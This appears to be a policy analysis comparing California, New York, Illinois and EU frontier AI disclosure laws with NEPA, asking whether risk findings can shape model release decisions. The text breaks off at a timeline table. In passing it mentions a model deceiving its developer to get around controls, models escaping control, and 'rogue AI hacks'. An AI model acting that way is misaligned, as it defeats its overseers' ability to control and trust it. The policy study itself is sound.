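# Whether Frontier AI Disclosure Laws Can Change Release Decisions or Only Document Them

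## What the frontier AI laws require of developers

Frontier AI disclosure laws require developers of the most capable AI models to assess severe risks, document how they manage them, and publish or report part of the result. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers the same models and some less powerful ones. All four regimes cover the most serious dangers that researchers associate with these models, including help with building weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control.

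A company might discover, three weeks before launch, that its newly trained model could give a novice expert-level help in making a biological weapon. A law might require the company to report the finding to a government office or publish a summary, without restricting the launch. It might also go further and require the company to present the finding to the executives who choose the launch date, or to withhold the model.

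### Who the laws cover, and what counts as release

The three state laws share a vocabulary, which comes from the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large frontier developer* also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates. The duties to assess risk fall almost entirely on large frontier developers. A start-up that raises billions from investors and trains a frontier model but has little revenue must publish a short report with items like the release date, languages and intended uses, but not a risk assessment.

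The *release decision* is the developer's choice to make a model available outside the company. SB 53 calls this "deploy", which it defines as offering a frontier model to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access that a developer gives an outsider mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so sending an early version to a testing laboratory does not count as deployment. It also excludes *internal use*, which is use of the model within the company that built it, because a company's own staff are not a third party. None of the three state laws defines internal use, although each attaches some duties to it.

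The company with the weapon finding could use the model across its own offices indefinitely without deploying it, so none of the duties that start at deployment would apply.

### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a *frontier AI framework*, its own protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews all this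 "as part of the decision to deploy". When it releases a new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a *transparency report* that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use, by default every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents. Both are exempt from public-records requests. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties.

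California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as one way a model could do this, but excludes information that is already public. Testers therefore have to determine what the model adds. If it adds something real, the company includes the weapon finding in the assessments it makes under its framework and summarizes them in the transparency report at release. The company may redact details to protect public safety or its trade secrets, and here it probably would. The finding does not require an incident report, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened and the fourth involves a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. If the company shelves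 the model and never uses it, the law does not require it to tell anyone outside about the finding.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover that year's OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, thought this was a mistake. California has since made mostly minor additions to its rules. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new laws on auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for state-credentialed auditors, and AB 1405 creates a mandatory register of auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit. In September 2026, Newsom also ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory verification and on "kill switches" for shutting models down.

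New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives this timeline. The amendment replaced the Act's whole text, dropping a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. It brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", in the words of *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) uses California's definitions and requires nearly all the same documents. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator,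 receives the incident reports and internal-use summaries. The office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements, while California's Office of Emergency Services has no general power to do so. The Attorney General can sue for violations.

New York law bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement. This is a weaker check than a licence, because the items the statute lists for the statement are the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, which a developer with a dangerous model can supply as easily as any other.

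Illinois came third, with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies its main addition as a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. Otherwise the Act largely copies California's document requirements, has its own version of New York's filing rule, and sends the paperwork to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The state Attorney General enforces it. Law firms have summarised the start dates differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the filing rule and whistleblower protections in January 2027 and the framework and audits in January 2028, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms those dates.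 The Act gives no separate start date for transparency reports, incident reports or internal-use summaries, so on a plain reading they all begin when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. On that reading, a large developer must spend 2027 summarising assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. This is mostly a theoretical problem, because SB 53 already requires the same companies to have a framework.

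These state laws have no federal counterpart. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, describes an administration hostile to state AI laws. The administration's June 2026 order set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models. For now the American rules come from the three states, and Davis Wright Tremaine regards them as a de facto national standard because the companies sell nationwide.

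### The European Union

One part of the EU AI Act covers *general-purpose AI models*. Every provider of such a model (the Act's term for its developer) must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers of models with *systemic risk* must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, and report incidents. The definition printed with the Act's *Article 55* ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most capable models and to significant effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that helps to make biological weapons clearly fits this definition. A model that manipulates people on a large scale might also fit, though the American laws would not cover it unless it also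 led to mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. CSIS also found that the EU's size thresholds are lower than the American ones and that smaller models can be designated directly.

The EU AI Act, which calls release "placing on the market", also mostly leaves the period before release unregulated. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

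The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission delayed its AI Office's power to enforce them by one year for new models and two years for models already on the market. Enforcement against new models began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). No American state office has a comparable right to access a model and test it.

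Most of the practical detail is in a voluntary *Code of Practice*, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A signatory with a systemic-risk model writes a Safety and Security Framework, much like the American frontier AI framework, and sends the AI Office a *Model Report* on that model's risks. The European Commission promises to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, which it says is more predictable and less burdensome. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the whole Act. For the developer with the weapon finding, the main difference from California is that the Model Report goes to a regulator that can ask follow-up questions, while the transparency report goes to the public with redactions.

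### Three tests

The findings of California's SB 53 say the legislature intends to create "more transparency", and that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to the risks they can foresee. New York's law repeats this sentence almost word for word. Both laws mention due care only in their findings and do not require it in their operative provisions, though they leave in place duties under other law, such as negligence law.

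Some people who study these laws think transparency is the right goal at this stage. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy: companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) defends mandated transparency as the place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If they are right, it is a little unfair to fault SB 53 for leaving release decisions alone, since it was never meant to control them. Still, the legislature acknowledged in its remark about due care that safety depends partly on what developers decide, and a disclosure duty might or might not affect those decisions.

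Environmental law has long faced the same problem. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study environmental effects before they take major actions, so that the study can shape the decision instead of only recording it. Lawyers call such a duty *action-forcing*. Judging the AI laws by that aim, and then by a stricter one, gives three tests.

A risk finding can affect a release decision only if it comes before that decision. If a company learns about a weapon risk after launch, or writes the assessment after setting the release date, the finding can help with the next model but is too late for the current one.

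A law meets this test only if it requires the people who decide whether to launch a model to consider the report's findings, in a way an outsider could check. Otherwise, a safety team could finish its report on time without the decision-makers ever reading it.

Whether a law can block a release depends on the kind of duty it imposes. A *procedural* duty requires a company to assess and publish, whatever it then decides, so a company that has read and discussed a finding could still launch. A *substantive* duty limits the decision itself, for example by forbidding release above a certain level of risk. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), though influential, contains no such ban.

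## How NEPA makes agencies consider harm before they act

NEPA does not ban projects, but lawsuits under it have paused the licensing of nuclear power plants, suspended a plan to hunt whales and delayed an oil railway. Outsiders can sue an agency for deciding before it has studied the harm or for treating the study as a formality.

### The origin of "action-forcing"

Senator Henry Jackson of Washington introduced the bill in February 1969. According to *Addressing the Quiet Crisis*, the Federal Highway Administration's history of the Act, his first version provided for environmental research and a council to advise the President, but did not require anyone to review individual projects.

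The idea for the review came from Lynton Caldwell, an Indiana University professor and consultant to Jackson's committee. At the bill's only Senate hearing, on 16 April 1969, he warned the senators that "a mere statement of desirable outcomes" would not be enough. He proposed that agencies include an evaluation of environmental effects in each proposal they submitted, and that licensing bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission also face environmental requirements. He called these measures "action-forcing". The profile *Lynton Caldwell* traces the environmental impact statement to that testimony.

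Jackson's committee adopted the phrase and, for a while, a tougher version of the idea. Its July report on the bill, the Senate Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1969), includes a text that would have required the responsible official to find, in writing, that any unavoidable harm was "justified by other stated considerations of national policy". The Act that Congress passed in December requires only "a detailed statement" of the harm, so officials must describe it, but NEPA itself does not make them claim that the project is worth it.

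Debate centred on the advisory council, and hardly anyone noticed the clause. The historian J. Brooks Flippen, quoted in the highway agency's history, found that nobody in the White House recognised the clause's significance before President Nixon signed the Act on 1 January 1970.

### From proposal to lawsuit

The Uinta Basin Railway in Utah shows the whole sequence. Seven counties wanted to build 88 miles of track to carry crude oil out of the basin. Under federal law they needed approval from the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, and they applied in 2020.

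The duty to study harm applies to a "major Federal action". The current text of the U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025) defines this as an action that the agency determines is "subject to substantial Federal control and responsibility". The definition excludes non-federal projects with little or no federal money, and those in which federal involvement is too small for any agency to control the outcome. When a private or local project needs a federal permit, the agency's decision on the permit is the action that calls for a study. In Utah, that action was the Board's decision whether to approve the line.

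The agency then works out how much study is required. Legal Planet's *The 2023 NEPA Amendments* (2024) lists the decisions that need none, including types of action that an agency has already classed as normally harmless and decisions in which the agency has no authority to consider the environment. If the effects look minor or uncertain, the agency writes an *environmental assessment* of up to 75 pages. It then either issues a *finding of no significant impact*, which ends the review, or decides to do the full study. The agency has to commission new research only if it needs the research to choose sensibly among the alternatives and can get it at reasonable cost and speed.

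For a project with significant foreseeable effects, section 102(2)(C) requires an *environmental impact statement*. It must cover five things:

- the reasonably foreseeable effects of the project
- the harms that nobody could avoid if it went ahead
- a reasonable range of alternatives, including the effects of doing nothing
- the relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity
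- any irreversible commitment of federal resources

The agency has to consult other federal agencies with relevant expertise before it finishes the statement. The company or local government behind the project may write the statement, but the agency must supervise the work, evaluate the result independently and take responsibility for its contents.

When an agency announces that it will prepare a statement, it must ask the public for comments on alternatives and effects. The railway Board also published a draft in October 2020, held six public meetings and collected more than 1,900 comments. Its final statement, published in August 2021, was more than 3,600 pages long. Congress has since capped these documents at 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, not counting appendices, and has given agencies two years to finish them.

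The statement then has to "accompany the proposal" through the agency's review, and the official in charge decides. In December 2021 the Board approved the railway, concluding that its transport and economic benefits outweighed the harms in the statement. The requirement for a formal record of the decision came from regulations by the White House Council on Environmental Quality, the advisory body that NEPA created, rather than from the Act itself. Under those regulations, agencies had to list the alternatives they had considered and explain whether they had adopted every practicable way of avoiding harm.

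NEPA also has no clause on lawsuits, so opponents usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. A Colorado county and several environmental groups challenged the railway in the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2023 the court found the study too narrow and cancelled both the study and the approval. The counties behind the railway then could not build it until the Board redid the work or a higher court reversed the ruling.

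### Reading the study and doing it on time

An agency could, in theory, write a thorough environmental impact statement and then ignore it. The Atomic Energy Commission came close to doing this in its first NEPA rules, and opponents of a nuclear plant on Chesapeake Bay sued. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971) remains the strongest judicial account of what it means to consider a finding.

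The Commission's staff prepared an environmental statement for each plant and sent it to a hearing board with the licence application, but the board was to ignore environmental questions unless someone at the hearing raised them. The Commission argued that this was enough because the Act only required the statement to "accompany" the proposal. The judges thought this reading made "a mockery of the Act" and wrote that NEPA "was meant to do more than regulate the flow of papers". They ruled that the board had to examine the statement and weigh the environmental costs itself, even if nobody objected. They thought it unrealistic to expect an opponent with enough information, energy and money to turn up every time.

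The judges also faulted the Commission for barring environmental issues from hearings announced before March 1971, which was fourteen months after the Act took effect. They objected, too, that the Commission accepted other agencies' certificates that a plant met their standards. A plant can meet a water-quality standard and still do enough damage to outweigh its benefits, and only the Commission could compare the two.

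The ruling also covered plants already under construction. The Commission had promised to write environmental statements for them but refused to act on the statements until the plants were finished and their owners applied for operating licences. By then, the court said, changes might cost so much that the hearing would become "a hollow exercise". It told the Commission to consider changes during construction and to think seriously about a temporary halt while it did so. The Commission stopped licensing nuclear plants for eighteen months to rewrite its rules, according to Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*. It licensed the Chesapeake Bay plant in 1974.

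An agency can also get the timing wrong by making promises before it studies the environmental effects. In 1995 the Makah, a tribe in Washington State with a treaty right to hunt whales, asked the US government to help it resume hunting after a seventy-year break. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement with the tribe in March 1996 and promised to ask the International Whaling Commission for a quota. NOAA did not start an environmental assessment until opponents complained in June 1997. It signed a second agreement on 13 October 1997 and issued its finding of no significant impact four days later.

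In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the Ninth Circuit held by two votes to one that the assessment came too late. NOAA had already made an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources" by signing the 1996 agreement, because a later finding of serious harm could have put it in breach of contract. The majority thought it "highly likely" that this commitment had slanted the assessment. It told the lower court to have the government set aside its finding of no significant impact, suspend the agreement and start the assessment again, and it required the agencies to prove that the new assessment was objective.

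Under the majority's narrow rule, an agency can prefer one option and begin preliminary planning before the study starts. NOAA could even have signed the agreement if it had made its promise conditional on the environmental finding.

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld's dissent raised a serious problem that arises with any assessment by an interested party. He argued that agencies always want a particular answer, so a court should check whether the assessment's facts are wrong. Nobody had found anything wrong with this one. He warned that if judges punish signs of a preference, officials will keep their preferences off the record and pick report-writers they can rely on to agree. He also thought NOAA had committed itself to very little, since the tribe still needed an international quota and domestic regulations before it could hunt.

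Kleinfeld was probably right that judges cannot police motives, but the majority's test does not require them to. A court or an outsider can compare the date of a signed contract with the date of a study.

The agencies wrote a new assessment, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that one too in *Anderson v. Evans*, concluding that substantial questions remained about the effects of the hunt. The court also held that the tribe needed a waiver under the Marine Mammal Protection Act, as The Seattle Times' *Makah whale hunts illegal* (2003) reported. NEPA would have let the government approve the hunt after an adequate study, whatever the study showed, but without a waiver the hunt was illegal.

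### What a court cannot demand

The appeals court in *Calvert Cliffs* said judges could reverse a decision on its merits only if the agency had balanced costs and benefits arbitrarily or clearly given the environment too little weight. The Supreme Court has since taken away most of that power.

The main case concerned a proposed ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State's Methow Valley that lies on the migration route of the state's largest deer herd. In its environmental impact statement, the US Forest Service predicted that the pine marten and the nesting goshawk would disappear from the development area. The state's game department warned that the deer herd could shrink by more than half, while the Forest Service estimated a possible loss of 15 percent and printed the state's view alongside its own. The regional forester then approved a resort with 16 lifts and room for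 8,200 skiers, the second-largest version under consideration.

A lower court ruled that the Forest Service had to develop measures to reduce environmental harm before issuing a permit. The Supreme Court reversed this in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), holding that NEPA "does not mandate particular results". Once an agency has identified the environmental harm, it may decide that other values matter more. The justices reasoned that an environmental impact statement can still affect the decision, because officials have the information before they commit resources and the public gets it in time to comment and press for changes. Lawyers describe NEPA as a procedural law because of *Robertson*.

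Later rulings made it harder to stop work while an agency repairs a faulty study. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups challenged Navy sonar training off southern California, which they believed would injure whales and other marine mammals. The Navy had not prepared a full impact statement. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions lower courts had placed on the training. It held that plaintiffs seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely. The lower courts had required only a possibility of harm. The Court also found that the public interest in realistic training outweighed the plaintiffs' concerns.

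*Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) involved genetically engineered alfalfa that the Department of Agriculture had cleared for planting without an impact statement. A trial judge cancelled the clearance and banned nearly all planting nationwide until the department finished the statement. The Supreme Court overturned the ban, ruling that judges may not presume that a NEPA violation justifies an injunction and must apply the ordinary test for granting one. The cancellation stood because nobody had appealed it. The department completed its impact statement that December and cleared the crop without restrictions a month later.

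Together, these cases show the difference between two remedies that people often confuse. A judge can cancel an approval, which puts the agency back where it was before it decided. A judge can also grant an injunction ordering somebody to stop, but only with evidence of likely harm.

The railway case weakened the first remedy as well. In the Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), all eight participating justices sided with the railway, and the five-justice majority opinion called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". Courts must now defer substantially to agencies on how detailed a statement should be and what it should cover. The Board did not have to analyse the extra oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage, because those were separate projects that it did not regulate. A court also no longer has to cancel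 an approval because the statement was faulty, unless there is reason to think that a fuller study might have led the agency to refuse the project.

That last point matters most for anyone who wants a finding to change a decision. Challengers must show that better information could have altered the outcome, which is hard to prove about an agency that wanted to approve the project. The lawyer Sean Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expects more projects to go ahead even after a court finds an error. Columbia Law School's blog post *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified, modified or replaced the old standard.

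### The rules since 2025

For more than four decades, agencies followed detailed NEPA regulations issued by the Council on Environmental Quality. In 2024 an appeals court concluded in *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA* that the Council had no power to issue binding rules, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the Council to withdraw the regulations. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) gives this history. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) ended the regulations on 11 April 2025, and the Council made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026.

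The Act still binds every federal agency. Each agency now works mainly from its own procedures, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. The Council still publishes nonbinding guidance. In the September 2025 version, it told agencies they need to consider only the "proposed action at hand", according to Harvard Law School's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026).

Some of NEPA's best-known features came partly or wholly from the withdrawn rules. The Ninth Circuit's majority in the whaling case relied on one regulation that required agencies to study effects "at the earliest possible time" and another that barred them from using a study to justify decisions they had already made. The statute doesn't directly require the round of public comment on a draft, which drew the 1,900 comments in Utah. It only requires the agency to invite comments when it announces the study.

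The principle that agencies should study harm before deciding has firmer support. The environmental impact statement must still be part of the recommendation on a proposal, and the Act defines a proposal as a stage at which the agency "is actively preparing to make a decision". Older court rulings on timing also remain. But a challenger now has to rely on the statute, those rulings and whichever procedures the agency has chosen for itself.

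### Laws that limit the outcome

Two other environmental laws go further than NEPA and show what a substantive duty looks like in practice.

Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires every federal agency to ensure that its actions are not likely to jeopardise an endangered or threatened species, or to destroy habitat designated as critical to it. The agency consults federal wildlife experts, and if they conclude that a project would cause jeopardy, it generally has to change the project or drop it. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court applied this requirement literally and blocked a nearly finished dam to protect the snail darter, a small fish, because the Act did not allow the harm to be weighed against the dam's benefits. A hard limit like this moves the argument from the agency to the legislature, and Congress exempted the dam by statute the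 next year. Congress also set up a committee of senior officials who can grant exemptions in rare cases.

The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 applies to state and local agencies, including when they grant permits for private projects. An agency that finds a significant harm may not approve the project as proposed if a feasible alternative or mitigation measure would substantially lessen that harm. If nothing feasible would do enough, the agency can still approve the project, but it must state in writing which benefits override the remaining harm.

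California's rule resembles the version of NEPA that Jackson's committee reported in July 1969, which would have required an official to justify unavoidable harm. It also imposes a duty to mitigate the harm, which the lower court had tried to read into NEPA in the ski resort case. Neither California's rule nor the committee's bill prohibits a harmful project outright. California's agencies can approve one, but only after they have taken feasible steps to reduce the harm and stated their reasons in writing.

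### Whether NEPA changes projects

Critics say that NEPA produces paper and delay, and the Uinta railway gives them a good example. The Board wrote 3,600 pages and approved the line in 2021, but construction had not begun when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025. Schiff and Yates argue in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, that some lower courts turned a procedural duty into a tool for defeating infrastructure. The Washington Examiner's *Trump finalizes rollback of environmental rules blamed for crimping infrastructure* (2026) reported that the Council's chairman, Katherine Scarlett, declared in January 2026 that NEPA's "regulatory reign of terror" had ended.

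Within three years of the Act's passage, Caldwell worried instead that officials cared too much about the impact statement and too little about the goals it was supposed to serve.

Litigation under NEPA seems to be a smaller burden than the famous cases suggest. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported an estimate that about 95 percent of NEPA reviews are exclusions that need no detailed study, fewer than 5 percent are environmental assessments and fewer than 1 percent are full impact statements. The law scholars John Ruple and Kayla Race examined 1,499 court cases from 2001 to 2013 and estimated that about one NEPA decision in 450 ended up in court. That rate greatly understates the risk for large, controversial projects, because most NEPA decisions are routine matters that nobody would bother to challenge.

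The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, reviewed NEPA appeals in federal court from 2013 to 2022 and found that agencies won about 80 percent of them. The average case ended about four years after the agency had finished its review. Supporters of NEPA can argue that most reviews are sound, while critics can answer that opponents of a project need only sue, even unsuccessfully, to impose years of uncertainty.

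Whether the studies change projects is harder to measure, and the Accountability Office found little information on either the costs or the benefits of NEPA reviews. Ruple and Mark Capone compared plans for oil and gas developments in the Mountain West before and after review, and found that the approved plans had lower predicted impacts than the initial ones. This is decent evidence that plans change during the process, but it doesn't prove that NEPA causes the change. A company that expects cuts may begin by asking for more than it needs, and actual impacts may differ from the predicted ones.

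NEPA's defenders plausibly argue that its paperwork is useful because agencies change their plans before they publish. An agency can save years by adding protections until a project's effects are no longer significant, because the project then needs only a short assessment instead of a full impact statement. A reader of the published finding would see only the modest project that resulted.

The case records contain a little evidence of this. While NOAA was preparing its whaling assessment, it added a term to the second Makah agreement that kept the hunt in open ocean, apparently to protect the small group of whales that spend the summer near the coast. In the Methow Valley, the regional forester made the resort's permit depend on an agreement with the state and the county to reduce harm, although NEPA did not require him to. In both cases the officials adjusted a project they fully intended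 to approve.

Nobody has a good count of the projects that agencies abandoned early because they expected the environmental study to show serious harm. Such projects leave few records, and agencies would have dropped some of them anyway for lack of money or support. The evidence therefore supports the moderate claim that the process often reduces the harm a project does but seldom stops the project.

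### What gives a finding its force

A finding under NEPA has influence because several conditions hold at once.

An agency has to do its environmental study early, because once it has signed a contract or allowed a plant to be built, it has a financial or legal reason to dislike unfavorable findings. Judges have treated the moment of commitment as the deadline.

Officials must also weigh the finding, and under *Calvert Cliffs* merely having the document does not satisfy that duty. After *Seven County*, however, courts will give agencies more latitude over how thorough the study is.

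Outsiders can sue to enforce both requirements. The plaintiffs in these cases included a county, a congressman, local residents and environmental groups, and none of them had to persuade a government lawyer to sue for them. By comparison, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under California's SB 53.

A court can then stop the work, most simply by cancelling the approval, so agencies have a reason to do the study properly the first time. Unlike NEPA, laws that make factories publish their toxic emissions rely mainly on publicity.

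All of this depends on a government decision. In the railway case, the court could cancel the Board's approval, and the Board had to study the line because nobody could build it without permission. A company that releases an AI model usually needs no federal licence, permit or grant, so there is no official decision that a study could inform or a judge could set aside. The filing rules in New York and Illinois come closest to creating one, but they do not require an official to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. NEPA exempts a federal agency in the same position, on the reasoning that a study is of no use to an agency that has no authority to act on its findings.

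## Whether the risk finding must exist before release

Courts applying NEPA require an agency to finish its study before it commits itself. The frontier AI laws set a later deadline, the day the model becomes available outside the company. Executives may have decided to launch weeks earlier.

### Four dates in a release

The phrase "before release" does not distinguish between four events that can fall weeks apart: testers finish assessing the model, managers decide to launch it, a regulator receives the result, and the public receives it, usually in shortened form.

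It matters most that the assessment comes before the release decision, because managers cannot act on a result they do not have. The date the regulator receives the finding matters if the regulator can act on it, and the date the public receives it matters if people have time to object. The Board published its draft statement on the Utah railway fourteen months before it approved the line, which gave opponents plenty of time.

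The consequences of a late finding depend on the kind of release. If a bad result comes in after release, a company can restrict or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it has published for anyone to download. SB 53 has the same timing rule for both kinds of release.

### California's wording

As enacted, section 22757.12(c) of California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new or substantially changed model. The report must summarise both the catastrophic-risk assessments "conducted pursuant to" the company's frontier AI framework and their results.

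A company cannot summarise the results of a test it has not run, so every assessment in the report must be finished by release day. But the clause sets no minimum time between assessment and release, so the company can finish its last assessment in the morning and publish the report and the model together that afternoon. The report must give the model's release date, but not the date of any assessment or of the decision to launch, so a reader cannot tell whether the assessments came before the decision.

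The clause also covers only the assessments that the framework calls for. If a company's framework schedules some tests for after launch, the company may leave them out of the report. It probably could not postpone all its tests, because a framework must cover how the company reviews its assessments and mitigations "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. A company that did all its testing after launch would have nothing to review, and the Attorney General could argue that its framework lacked a required topic.

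SB 53 requires a company to describe how it reviews risk assessments as part of "the decision to deploy" and then to follow that description, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. This indirect requirement is the closest the law comes to requiring a risk finding before a decision. If the company writes that its executives will read the full assessment before they choose a launch date, they must do so in that order. If it writes only that senior staff review safety information before launch, a meeting the evening before is enough. SB 53 also does not define "the decision to deploy," so a company could treat its final sign-off as the decision, even if it had set the date and told its customers a month earlier.

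The company also has some control over which releases require a report. Its framework must explain how it decides when a changed model is different enough to need a new one, so a developer that ships frequent small updates may go a long time between reports. A preview programme for a few chosen customers can also mix evaluation with use, and only the use counts as deployment.

There are good reasons to require publication only "concurrently" with release. Developers may keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so a report published a month ahead might describe a version that nobody will use, and it would tell competitors what was coming. But a company can finish its assessment privately and publish it later, so these reasons do not justify letting managers decide on release before they have seen the assessment.

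### New York and Illinois

New York has the same gap, since it also lets a company publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's and California's frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

The one document New York requires earlier is a disclosure statement, which a large developer must have on file before it develops a frontier model in the state. The statement doesn't include a risk finding. Developers must renew it every two years, and the state's new oversight office can fine them $1,000 for each day they go without one.

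The office may be able to improve on this by using its power to write rules. It could plausibly require companies to state when they finished their assessments and when they approved the launch, so that outsiders could compare the two dates. No one knows yet how it will use that power.

Illinois also requires a transparency report like California's, and its yearly audit is not tied to model releases. A company could train, approve and launch a model between two audits. Months later, an auditor might still discover that managers had approved the launch before testing finished, which would be a breach if the company's framework promised to finish testing first.

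### The European sequence

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets more dates than any of the American laws, but those dates apply only to companies that sign it. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired the expert groups that drafted its safety and security chapter.

The signatory's first deadline is to confirm its Safety and Security Framework, which it must do within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework describes the company's risk tiers, the mitigations each tier calls for and how the company judges whether a risk is acceptable. Because this is a method and not a risk finding, a company could confirm the framework without having tested the new model at all.

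The finding comes from a full risk assessment, which a signatory must carry out "at least before placing the model on the market". The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still fit. It must also run lighter evaluations throughout the model's life, at points it chooses in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute or a stage of development. It should therefore normally have some evidence about a model well before the full assessment.

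The Code then calls for the Model Report, which the company must give the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The company can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and if the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report has to explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would undermine that view, and how it decided to go ahead. It must also describe any material change the model makes to the wider risk landscape. The evaluation results, sample outputs and outside evaluators' reports can come later. For about three weeks after launch, then, the AI Office might have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

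Even so, the Code ties the decision to the risk finding much more directly than SB 53 does. Signatories commit to basing their decision to proceed on whether they find the risk acceptable, and they must tell the regulator how they decided. A company that approved a launch before assessing the model would have to admit this in its report or misdescribe what happened.

Europe's rules are weakest on public disclosure. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the Code sets no deadline for it. California entitles the public to a redacted summary on release day, so Europeans may get one later than Californians or not at all, although their regulator sees far more than California's does.

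The rule for updates is stricter than the rule for first releases in one respect. A signatory that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety case must complete the new assessment and the updated report before offering the changed version. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the update.

### A model released on day 60

Suppose a large company finishes training a model on day 0 and releases it on day 60 in California, New York and the European Union. The company has signed the EU Code, New York's law is in force, and there are no public holidays. These are the latest dates on which it could lawfully complete each step.

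| Step | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Already in force on day 0 | Day 46, or four weeks after notifying the Commission if that is earlier |
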